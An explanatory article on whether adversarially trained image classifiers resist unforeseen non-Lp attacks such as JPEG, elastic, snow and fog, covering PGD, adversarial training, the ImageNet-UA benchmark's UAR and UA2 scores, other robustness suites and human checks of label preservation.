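# Do Adversarially Trained Image Classifiers Resist Attacks They Never Saw, and Does Scale Help?

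## What is an unforeseen attack, and why is a small pixel budget not enough?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "stop sign" or "black swan". Good classifiers make few mistakes on ordinary photographs, but most still fail on photographs altered to fool them, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. Such a photograph is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong although its true label has not changed. The best-tested remedy is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own network throughout training and teach it the right answer on the attacked images. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, counted it among the few defences that nobody had yet defeated. That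 record concerns the kind of attack the developers trained against, and a real attacker may use a different kind.

### Threat models and budgets

A threat model specifies what changes an attacker may make to an image and what the attacker knows about the model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also include the attacker's goal, which may be any wrong answer or a specific one. They argue that without a stated threat model, either no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness or almost any could.

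They assume the worst case, a white-box attacker who has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute how the output responds to a small change in any pixel. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs. A model that resists white-box attacks also resists black-box attacks, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

On permitted changes the usual choice is a limit on size. Write the image as a list x of numbers, one per colour channel per pixel, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). The attacker adds a second list δ of the same length, and a norm measures how big δ is:

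- L∞ is the largest single change anywhere in δ.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.

An Lp attack keeps one of these norms under a budget ε, so the images it may produce form a "ball" around the original. An L∞ budget suits a faint change spread over the whole picture, while an L1 budget suits a strong change in a few places.

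The balls have very different shapes, as an example from ImageNet shows. ImageNet has about 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, and it is a harder test than the small, low-resolution pictures, such as those in CIFAR-10, used in much of the research on adversarial training. Classifiers usually take in ImageNet pictures at 224×224 pixels, which gives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values per image. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, test classifiers at L∞ = 4/255, L2 = 2 and L1 = 75. Image files store brightness in 256 levels, so 4/255 means four levels. If an attacker moves every value by four levels, the L2 length of the change is 4/255 × √150,528, about 6.1, and the L1 length is 4/255 × 150,528, about 2,361. The change equals the L∞ budget but is about three times the L2 budget and over thirty times the L1 budget.

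| Change to the image | L∞ (budget 0.016) | L2 (budget 2) | L1 (budget 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moved by 4/255 | 0.016 | 6.1 | 2,361 |
| Every value moved by 1/255 | 0.004 | 1.5 | 590 |
| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 25 black pixels turned white | 1 | 8.7 | 75 |
| One-pixel stripes shifted by one pixel | 1 | 388 | 150,528 |

None of the three budgets allows every change that another allows. For example, turning 25 pixels white stays within the L1 budget but exceeds the other two. Turning even one pixel white exceeds the L∞ budget by a factor of more than 60.

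### How the attack and the training work

Finding the most damaging image in a ball means searching in 150,528 dimensions. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network with weights θ puts less probability on the true label y. Under an L∞ budget, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

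For each value in the image, the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss. The attack moves every value by α in that direction, and the projection Π returns any value that has left the allowed range to the nearest edge. For example, a value at level 100 with a budget of four levels may lie anywhere from 96 to 104. If a random start puts it at 103 and the gradient is positive, a step of two levels takes it to 105, and the projection returns it to 104. The rest of the image has also changed, so the gradient may be negative at the next step, which would lower the value to 102.

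Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built adversarial training around this search. For an Lp budget their objective reads

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation within budget that causes the highest loss. The developer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data.

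Each training step begins with a batch of labelled images. PGD runs for a few steps on each image, with the weights held fixed, and produces an attacked copy (Singh and colleagues use two steps of a PGD variant). The developer then computes the gradient of the loss on these copies, this time with respect to the weights and using the original labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The next time the same image is used, its old attacked copy is out of date because the weights have changed. PGD has to run again, which is why adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

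If the worst-case loss is small everywhere, no allowed perturbation can fool the network. Mądry and colleagues correctly call this a guarantee, but it covers only perturbations within the pixel budget. They left richer notions of visual similarity to future research.

Even inside the ball, a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of that loss can round to exactly zero, which leaves PGD no direction to follow. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant doesn't change its decisions, but on one published model it was enough to make PGD succeed.

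Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, and Square Attack is a black-box attack that needs no gradients. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, runs the four in sequence, each on the images the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier ones. When Croce and Hein tried the ensemble on more than 50 published classifiers, it gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. The measured accuracy is still an upper bound on true robustness, since a better attack may find examples that these four missed.

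### The networks

Four families of network appear often in this literature. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image layer after layer. It also has shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block. A ConvNeXt is a modernised ResNet that borrows design choices from transformers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, often 16×16 pixels, and uses attention to relate every patch to every other. A Swin transformer applies attention within local windows and merges patches in deeper layers, so its resolution falls with depth, as in a convolutional network.

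Many of these networks are first pretrained on other images. Supervised pretraining relies on class labels. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels and trains the network on a task made from the images themselves, such as recognising that two crops come from the same photograph. Image-text pretraining, also called contrastive, teaches a network to match pictures with their captions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists 36 models that cover all these kinds. Its supervised models learned from at most 14 million images and its image-text models from at least 400 million, so comparing kinds of pretraining across such models also means comparing amounts of data.

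### What the ball leaves out

Shifting an image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The L∞, L2 and L1 distances between the two images are 1, 388 and 150,528, all the largest possible, but a person still sees the same stripes. If the stripes are eight pixels wide, the same shift changes only about one column in eight, which lowers the L2 and L1 distances but leaves the L∞ distance at 1.

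Ordinary pictures behave in much the same way. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a one-pixel shift is subtle to people but large in any Lp measure for most images. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) plots the L2 and L∞ distances as a handwritten digit slides across its frame, and small shifts produce large distances even though the digit stays the same. A change can also be noticeable when its Lp distance is small. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of faint noise on a clean, uniform surface, which people notice although it lies inside the ball. A bigger budget would not solve this, because admitting the shifted stripes would require an ε of 1 in the L∞ norm, and that ball contains every possible image.

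Real attackers also have little reason to stay within a small pixel budget. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who restream a pay-per-view boxing match and crop the picture or re-film a television screen to get past an automatic copyright filter. Their viewers tolerate the result. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need undetectable changes and found no compelling example.

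Carlini and colleagues concede that the Lp threat model is "highly limited", but argue that its precise definition lets researchers measure progress, and that a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. That seems right, but it only makes Lp robustness a minimum requirement. Meeting it doesn't show whether a model will also resist attacks outside the Lp budget.

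### Attacks the builders did not plan for

Online advertising is the usual practical motive for studying unforeseen attacks. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) write in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that advertisers use perturbed pixels to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. They cite *AdVersarial*, in which Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) fooled seven ad detectors with 100% success, but with perturbed ads the researchers had made themselves. The contest that study documents on the live web was over page code. Ad blockers searched for the markup behind Facebook's "Sponsored" label, and Facebook kept rewriting that markup.

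One of those attacks shows the weakness of pixel budgets. A detector that compared compact fingerprints of a logo was immune to small pixel noise, but it failed when the researchers added up to three transparent rows and columns to the logo, even though the ad looked identical on the page.

Tramèr and colleagues disagree with Gilmer and colleagues on one point, because they think ad blocking is a setting where attackers do need imperceptible changes. Either way, they expect the defender to do badly. An ad blocker runs on the user's machine, so an advertiser can download it and take as long as they like to prepare attacks. Retraining the blocker takes much more work than making a new attack, and they think it is unlikely to help against new kinds of perturbation.

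An unforeseen attack is one that the model's builders did not use in training or tuning. Kang and colleagues add that it must not change the true label as a person sees it. The term describes what the builders knew, whereas "non-Lp attack" describes how the change is bounded, for example by how far pixels move or how dense added snow is. Warping is a non-Lp attack, but it is not unforeseen for a network trained on warped images. An L1 attack is unforeseen for a network trained only against L∞ noise, and Kang and colleagues included one in the first version of ImageNet-UA, their suite of test attacks.

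Carryover is the robustness to unforeseen attacks that a model gains by training against other attacks. In the simplest setup Singh and colleagues tried, a small ConvNeXt trained only against L∞ attacks classified 64.0% of unaltered images correctly. At the budgets given above, its accuracy was 37.1% under L∞ attack, 28.9% under L2 attack and 8.8% under L1 attack, so there was considerable carryover to L2 but little to L1.

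Many authors call this carryover "transfer", as does OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of Kang and colleagues' work. But "transfer" also refers to black-box transfer, which means using attack images made against one model to fool another. Unlike carryover, which helps defenders, black-box transfer helps attackers, because they don't need the target's weights. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that it often succeeds.

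Unforeseen attacks also differ from corruptions, which are random distortions such as noise, blur or fog that nobody has optimised against the model. Kang and colleagues found that random fog and snow did little harm, while optimised versions caused confident errors, even though the optimised snowflakes were fainter than the random ones. More random testing would not replace testing with optimised attacks. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random draws, a test of a million draws has less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

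When a test includes several attacks, the overall score depends heavily on how the results are combined. Suppose attack A fools a classifier on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and attack B fools it on images 5 to 8. Accuracy is 60% under each attack, so average accuracy is also 60%. But an attacker who can choose between A and B for each image succeeds on eight of the ten, so union accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack, is 20%.

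Tramèr and Boneh (2019) define both measures in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* and consider the union more natural for security. *RAMP* (2024), a paper on training against several norms at once, also uses the union as its main score. The 2023 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) instead reports an average over eight attacks, so a model can score well there and still have much lower union accuracy.

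The same choice comes up in training. According to *RAMP*, training on the strongest attack for each image gives good union accuracy but somewhat lowers clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), while training on the average of the attacks tends to give better clean accuracy but lower union accuracy. Union accuracy assumes that the attacker uses one attack at a time. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for a simple linear classifier, an attacker who combines L∞ noise with a small rotation or shift, each at reduced strength, fools the model more often than one who must choose between them.

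## How do fog, snow, JPEG and elastic attacks work, and how are they scored?

An Lp attack adds a list of numbers δ straight to the pixels. ImageNet-UA, the suite of test attacks introduced above, uses a more general recipe that can also draw snow or bend the picture. In its 2023 version, Kaufmann and colleagues write every attack as a function A, which takes the original image x and some settings δ and returns a distorted image:

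$$x_{\text{adv}} = A(x,\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

For snow, A draws flakes over the photograph, and δ sets how bright each flake is. The norm is still L2 or L∞, but it limits these settings instead of the pixel changes, so the pixels may change by much more than a pixel budget would allow. An Lp attack is the special case A(x, δ) = x + δ.

PGD searches for the settings that raise the classifier's loss most. Each step needs the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, so A has to be differentiable. Suppose a flake covers three pixels with weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and each unit of extra brightness raises the loss by 2 at the first pixel, lowers it by 1 at the second and raises it by 4 at the third. Brightening the flake then changes the loss at a rate of 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so PGD brightens it. A pixel attack would darken the middle pixel, but the snow attack can't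 darken it separately because the three pixels belong to one flake.

Many earlier non-Lp attacks relied on a separate image generator or brute-force search. Kaufmann and colleagues wanted attacks that work on any dataset, take little longer than ordinary PGD and have an exactly defined set of permitted images.

### Frequencies, warps and colours

The JPEG attack changes the numbers stored in a compressed image file. A JPEG encoder separates brightness from colour, cuts the picture into small blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from a flat tone to fine stripes. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength, and the encoder rounds these coefficients to save space. The attack shifts every coefficient by up to ε, rounds the results, turns them back into pixels and passes the picture to the classifier. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which PGD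 can't use to choose a direction, so the attack uses a method by Shin and Song that makes this step differentiable. Each coefficient affects its whole block, so the attack adds faint wave patterns instead of the independent pixel noise that an Lp attack would add.

The elastic attack moves parts of an image without changing their brightness or colour. A field W gives every pixel a horizontal and a vertical displacement. In the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues limit each displacement to ε, whereas the 2023 version limits the L2 norm. The attack then smooths W with a 25×25 Gaussian kernel, a weighted average over each pixel's surroundings, to produce a field V in which neighbouring pixels move almost together. The new value at position (i, j) is the old value at (i, j) + V(i, j), which usually falls between pixels, so the attack interpolates. If V points a quarter of a pixel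 to the right, and the old values there are 100 and 140, the new value is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 140 = 110. Interpolation is differentiable, so PGD can adjust W.

Elastic is an adaptation of StAdv, an attack by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. StAdv also gives each pixel p a displacement (Δu, Δv), but it sets no fixed budget. It minimises the sum of two terms, L_adv + τL_flow. The first reaches zero once the network gives the attacker's chosen class the highest output. The second penalises uneven movement between each pixel and its neighbours q:

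$$L_{\text{flow}} = \sum_{p}\sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

If the whole picture slides sideways, every difference is zero and so is the penalty, but tearing an edge apart incurs a large penalty. Xiao and colleagues warped a photograph of a mountain bike so that a network classified it as "goldfish", "Maltese dog" or "tabby cat", and nearly 90% of the movement fell on the bike. They also showed 93 online workers pairs of original and warped images. The workers picked the warped image as more realistic in 47% of trials, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Unlike elastic's limit on W, a penalty doesn't define exactly which images the attacker may use, which is a drawback for a benchmark.

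ReColorAdv, from Laidlaw and Feizi's *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), changes an image's colours without moving its pixels. It applies a single function f to the colour of every pixel, so all pixels of one shade of red become the same new shade. This mostly preserves edges and shading, so the attack can change colours more than independent pixel noise could before a person notices.

ReColorAdv makes f adjustable by laying a grid over the colour space and choosing a new colour for each grid point. Colours between grid points become a blend of the new colours at the eight surrounding points. The main version uses CIELUV, a colour space in which distance roughly matches the difference people see, with a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 points. No grid colour may move more than 0.06 along any axis, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a penalty like StAdv's keeps similar colours moving in similar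 ways. If the grid is too fine along the brightness axis, the attack might turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. ReColorAdv cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 3.0%.

### Weather and overlays

The 2023 snow attack scatters points over an empty grid and applies a filter that turns each point into a flake. PGD then adjusts the value at each point, which changes the flake's intensity. The 2019 attack also optimised the direction of the snowfall.

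Fog builds on the diamond-square algorithm, a graphics method from 1982. The algorithm starts with a fog density at each corner of a square. The centre gets the average of the four corners plus a random offset, and the middle of each side gets the average of the nearest known points plus another offset. The algorithm then repeats the process on the four smaller squares this creates, using smaller offsets each time, until every pixel has a density. The attack optimises these offsets instead of drawing them at random. An early offset thickens the fog over a large part of the picture, while a late one affects only a few pixels.

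The 2023 score uses eight core attacks, each at three strengths. Fog is not among them.

| Attack | What happens to the image | What PGD adjusts | Norm | Low, medium and high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Faint wave patterns appear in each block | Frequency coefficients | L∞ | 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 |
| Elastic | The picture warps smoothly | Displacements | L2 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Snow | Flakes cover small areas | Intensity of each flake | L2 | 10, 15, 25 |
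| Gabor | Small patches of fading stripes cover it | Sparse values from which the patches grow | L∞ | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 |
| Wood | Rings like wood grain appear | Inputs to the sine waves that draw the rings | L∞ | 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 |
| Glitch | It turns greyer and splits into horizontal bars with misaligned colours | Colour shifts within each bar | L∞ | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 |
| Kaleidoscope | Randomly coloured polygons cover parts of it | Fill colours and brightness of border pixels | L∞ | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 |
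| Pixel | Square blocks blur towards their average colour | Degree of blurring in each block | L2 | 3, 5, 10 |

The budgets don't compare across rows. Snow's 15 limits the combined change to all the flakes, while JPEG's 3/255 limits each coefficient separately.

### How much the optimisation adds

A tester could also draw the settings at random many times and keep the worst result. Kaufmann and colleagues tried this with 1,000 random attempts per image, and mean accuracy over the attacks was still 74.1%, compared with 7.2% under gradient search. They don't say which model they attacked, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The elastic attack alone has 224 × 224 × 2 = 100,352 displacements to set, so 1,000 random draws cover almost none of the possible combinations.

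The attacks differ in how much of their damage comes from optimisation. On a sample of 1,000 test images, a standard ResNet-50 classified 75.2% of the clean images correctly, 74.8% with random, unoptimised snow and 3.1% with optimised snow. Kaleidoscope, which puts coloured polygons over the picture, cut accuracy to 6.3% before any optimisation and 4.3% after it. Because nearly all its damage comes from the polygons themselves, Kaleidoscope is closer to a harsh corruption than to an adversarial attack in the usual sense.

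Optimising the attacks can also reverse the ranking of two models, so testing only with random distortions can lead to choosing the wrong model for a setting with real attackers. With unoptimised versions of the eight attacks, a standard ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy and a ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks averaged 43.2%. With optimised versions, the standard model fell to 1.6% and the L2-trained model to 13.9%.

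### UAR and mUAR: scores relative to the best training

Accuracy alone is hard to interpret, because 30% could be a poor result against light snow and an excellent one against heavy snow. The 2019 score therefore compares a model with others that did train against the attack in question. Kang and colleagues define the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), as the best accuracy under attack A at budget ε that adversarial training against A achieves. They try several training budgets and keep the best result. The network is always a ResNet-50, and the data are ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR) then covers six budgets:

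$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

For the elastic attack, the six ATA values are 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5, and their sum is 402.3. A model with accuracies of 80, 70, 50, 30, 10 and 0 has a sum of 240, so its UAR is 59.7. This means its total accuracy is about 60% of what training on elastic attacks would have given. Because the ATA values are published, anyone can compute a UAR with six test runs and no training.

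UAR divides the sums instead of averaging six separate ratios, which makes the score steadier. At JPEG's largest budget, the ATA is only 1.1%, so a model with 3.3% accuracy there would have a ratio of 3. Compared with a model that matched the ATA, this one budget would raise its score by 33 points if the ratios were averaged, but by only 0.6 points under UAR.

The six budgets need to span a wide range because a test at one small budget can mislead. Kang and colleagues show an L2-trained model that seems to resist elastic attacks at small budgets but fails at large ones. Their range begins at the largest budget where an adversarially trained model still does about as well as an ordinary model does on clean images. It ends where the adversarially trained model's accuracy drops below 25% or where the images start to confuse people. They double the budget repeatedly between these limits and pick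 the six values whose ATAs are closest to those of the L∞ attack. For Gabor, they chose 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600 from ten candidates. The ATAs match only roughly across attacks. At the largest chosen budget, training on the attack gives 64.7% accuracy for fog and 1.1% for JPEG.

mUAR is a model's average score against six attacks, namely L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 14.0. Kang and colleagues ask developers not to train on any of the six, because the score would then no longer measure robustness to unforeseen attacks.

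### UA2 and the limits of a plain mean

The 2023 score, UA2 (unforeseen adversarial accuracy), drops the division and is the plain mean of a model's accuracies under the eight core attacks at one of three strengths. Kaufmann and colleagues use medium strength by default, after checking with human raters that people could still recognise the images. UA2 needs no reference models and covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but a percentage point now counts the same on a hard attack as on an easy one. The 2023 version also removes L1 and moves fog to a group of eleven extra attacks, which includes blur, polka dots and whirlpool-like warps. Developers may tune their defences on these extra attacks, so fog is not necessarily unforeseen for a model with a good UA2. An mUAR from 2019 and a UA2 from 2023 are not comparable, even though both carry the ImageNet-UA name.

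DINOv2 ViT-L, a large vision transformer with self-supervised pretraining and no adversarial training, had the highest UA2 in the 2023 tests. Its score of 27.7% is the average of its eight accuracies. It appears in the table beside ViT-B, a smaller vision transformer adversarially trained against L∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255.

| Attack (medium strength) | DINOv2 ViT-L | L∞-trained ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
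| JPEG | 14.3 | 52.6 |
| Elastic | 42.6 | 26.3 |
| Wood | 39.7 | 47.2 |
| Glitch | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | 8.1 |
| Pixel | 17.2 | 11.9 |
| Snow | 14.2 | 27.1 |
| Gabor | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| **UA2** | **27.7** | **25.8** |

DINOv2 leads the L∞-trained model by less than two points on UA2, but the two are vulnerable to different attacks. The L∞-trained model is 38 points better on JPEG, and DINOv2 is 38 points better on kaleidoscope. Their ranking depends on which attacks are in the core set. Without kaleidoscope, the L∞-trained model leads, averaging 28.3% to DINOv2's 25.1%. Random starting points can't explain differences of this size, since the UA2 of two ResNet-50s varied across five seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1 points or less. The choice of attacks matters far more, so a two-point lead on UA2 is weak evidence that a model is safer.

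DINOv2's union accuracy is also well below its UA2. It is at most 14.2%, the model's accuracy under snow, and could be as low as zero based on the eight averages alone. To measure it, a tester has to record which images the model still classifies correctly under each attack.

### Other suites

Croce and colleagues' *RobustBench*, the ranking described above, covers L∞ and L2 attacks and random corruptions, but no optimised weather or warping. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) ranks models against mixed attacks. It tests 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack: L1, L2, L∞, StAdv, ReColorAdv, elastic, two versions of JPEG, and attacks bounded by LPIPS, an estimate of how different two images look. It runs each type at 20 budgets, for 180 attacks in total. The largest budgets are well above the usual ones. For L∞, the largest is about 0.1, or 25 brightness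 levels, while most of the L∞-trained models in the ranking were trained at eight.

Dai and colleagues object to plain averages and to union accuracy because both depend on how hard the attacks are. If no model can beat random guessing on one attack, union accuracy will be below random guessing for every model. Their competitiveness ratio divides a model's accuracy under each attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained directly on that attack. One version averages these ratios over all attacks and budgets, and another takes the lowest ratio. Unlike UAR, the averaged version averages individual ratios, so it gives more weight to strong attacks where even the reference model does badly.

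The model with the best averaged ratio, 67.8, had trained on three Lp norms with extra data. A different model ranked first by the lowest ratio, with a score of only 3.3. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so this model is at most 3.3% accurate under at least one attack, while guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give 10%. When Dai and colleagues tracked models during training against LPIPS-bounded attacks, the averaged ratio generally rose while the lowest ratio fell, because accuracy under elastic attacks got worse. Elastic and StAdv attacks were generally the hardest for the 16 models.

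Their objection to union accuracy is fair if the aim is to compare training methods. But a security team needs to know how often an attacker will succeed, even when every other model would have failed too. Union accuracy measures this directly, while the competitiveness ratio measures how much a model could still improve, at least by the standard of a small network.

A third measure, the stability constant, is meant to detect sudden drops in accuracy. A model trained against L2 changes of up to 0.50 shouldn't lose most of its accuracy at 0.51. Dai and colleagues define an attack's strength as the error of the reference model trained on it. They then compare pairs of attacks whose strengths differ by at most three percentage points, where the defender trained on at least one of the two. The constant is the largest change in accuracy per unit of difference in strength. It is 1,901 for the model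 with the best average. A 19-point drop between two attacks whose strengths differ by 0.01 points would produce about that value, so the constant is sensitive to tiny errors in the reference accuracies.

The models in this ranking were trained on some of the test attacks. The leaderboard lists the share of test attacks used to train each defence, which is 8.8% for the model with the best average. ImageNet-UA's rules, by contrast, forbid any training on the scored attacks.

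In 2025, researchers were still assembling their own sets of attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* combines the eight core ImageNet-UA attacks with L2, L∞, StAdv and ReColorAdv, and reports both average and union accuracy. One of its models, trained against snow, averages 41.3% over the twelve attacks but has a union accuracy of 2.6%. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* uses 21 attacks on CIFAR-10. It trains a model briefly against one attack at a time and records how accuracy changes under the others, which reveals conflicts between attacks that don't show up in a single average.

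### Attacks that no suite contains

Dai and colleagues point out that infinitely many attacks leave an image's class visibly unchanged, so every suite has to pick a few. Each successful attack proves a weakness, so a low score is informative, but a high score is weaker evidence of robustness. One team designed or adapted all eight core attacks, choosing them for diversity and for staying effective against larger models. Because the eight aren't a random sample of what attackers might do, there is no sound way to calculate from them how a model will fare against a ninth attack.

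They also share a method that leaves out whole families of attack. *TaFD* (2026), a paper on defending against mixed attacks, lists several colour attacks beyond ReColorAdv, and attacks that search a model's latent variables for altered images that still look natural. ImageNet-UA avoids image generators because they would make the attacks slower to run and harder to bound. But real attackers don't need a neat bound, and good generators are now easy to get. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework in which people judge attacked images, includes attacks based on diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

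The measured accuracy may be too high even for the attacks in the suite, because the eight core attacks use plain PGD with a fixed step size. Under an ordinary L∞ attack at 4/255, DINOv2 ViT-L kept 15.3% accuracy against plain PGD, but its accuracy fell to 0% when Kaufmann and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's stronger methods. They didn't try a comparable upgrade on the core attacks, so it is unknown how far those accuracies would fall.

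Attackers can also combine distortions. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that noise and a uniform brightness change together can produce images that neither can produce alone. For example, suppose the noise can change each pixel by at most 0.03, and the brightness change multiplies all pixels by the same factor between 0.9 and 1.1. If two pixels have values 0.5 and 0.8, darkening by 10% gives 0.45 and 0.72, and adding 0.03 to the first gives 0.48 and 0.72. Noise alone can't produce this pair because the second pixel has changed by 0.08, and a brightness change alone can't because the first pixel has darkened by 4% and the second by 10%.

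Laidlaw and Feizi attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its accuracy was 59.2% under ReColorAdv, 53.6% under L∞ noise and 26.6% under StAdv, an average of 46.5%. When they applied all three attacks to the same image and optimised them together, accuracy fell to 5.7%.

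## When does an attack change what the image really shows?

For every accuracy given so far, an answer is wrong if it differs from the label the image had before the attack. This is fair only if the image still shows the same thing. If the snow attack has completely hidden a dog, "dog" is no longer the right answer, and a different answer isn't evidence of a weakness in the classifier.

### Label-preserving, imperceptible and unrestricted attacks

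A label-preserving attack does not change an image's true label. No formula gives the true label, so researchers have to ask people. *SCOOTER*, the framework for judging attacked images, defines an attack as label-preserving if the class most people choose for the altered image is the same as the one most people choose for the original.

An imperceptible attack leaves no visible sign that anyone has altered the picture. *SCOOTER* tests for this by having people rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passes if the average ratings of its images and of untouched ones differ by no more than 0.2. Whether an attack is imperceptible is separate from whether it changes what the image shows. Kaleidoscope's coloured polygons are obvious, but people can usually still name the object behind them. A careful edit that replaces a cat with a dog may look untouched, even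 though the correct label has changed.

An unrestricted attack has no fixed mathematical limit on the change. ImageNet-UA's snow attack is not unrestricted, because a norm limits the flakes. Papers define the term differently, though. *SCOOTER* calls an attack unrestricted if no Lp norm limits the pixel changes, but also requires them to be imperceptible. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) accepts any image, provided that people agree on what it shows. The 2018 definition suits security better, since many real attackers don't need to hide their changes.

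The same attack can preserve an image's true label at one budget and destroy it at another. Thin fog leaves a bus recognisable, but thick fog hides it, and then none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is right. The label is harder to judge under Mix, one of ImageNet-UA's eleven extra attacks, which blends a photograph with one from another class and optimises the proportions at each pixel. If a cat photograph contains only a little of a dog photograph, the right label is still "cat". Near an even blend, either label is defensible, and beyond that "dog" is better.

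A generated image may not be based on an original, in which case it has no earlier label to preserve. The attacker knows which class they requested, but the generator may have produced a different one. *AdvDiff* (2023) compares an attack based on a diffusion model with one based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator. When the goal was a mushroom that a classifier would mistake for another class, the GAN attack was more likely to produce an image of that other class. The classifier was then right, but an automatic score would count the attack as a success.

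### What people saw in the ImageNet-UA attacks

Kaufmann and colleagues checked their eight core attacks with paid raters in 2023. Raters chose each image's class from a list or marked the image as too corrupted. Four raters judged each image, and the majority vote counted as the human answer. The last column below is what remains after the two reported figures. It covers images that the majority put in the wrong class and any that had no majority.

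| Images | Correct (%) | Corrupted or ambiguous (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Gabor | 93.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| JPEG | 93.4 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Pixel | 92.6 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Elastic | 92.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Wood | 91.4 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Snow | 90.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Glitch | 80.2 | 16.0 | 3.8 |

Kaufmann and colleagues report that raters labeled an average of 91.2% of attacked images correctly, 4.2 points lower than for clean images. The results for their eight attacks average 90.8%, but the difference is too small to matter. Only Glitch is a clear problem, because raters marked about one in six of its images "corrupted", meaning too damaged or ambiguous to label. For the other attacks this option is a noisy measure, since raters chose it more often for clean images than for six of the eight attacks.

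These results lower the realistic ceiling for UA2 from 100% to about 91%, and for glitch alone to about 80%. A model might exceed these figures by using traces of the object that people miss, but we shouldn't expect it to. The best model in the 2023 tests, DINOv2 ViT-L, scored 27.7%, so damaged images account for only about nine of the 72 points it lost.

The true ceiling may be lower, because the study made the task easier for people than for the models. Raters were told that one of the listed labels was present and that they should avoid the "corrupted" option unless necessary. A rater who could make out only a patch of fur could rule out every vehicle on the list and guess from the rest. The list also came from a subset of ImageNet (200 classes according to the results, 100 according to the instructions), while the models chose among all 1,000. Raters could look up unfamiliar labels, but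 they averaged four seconds per image, so they can't have done so often.

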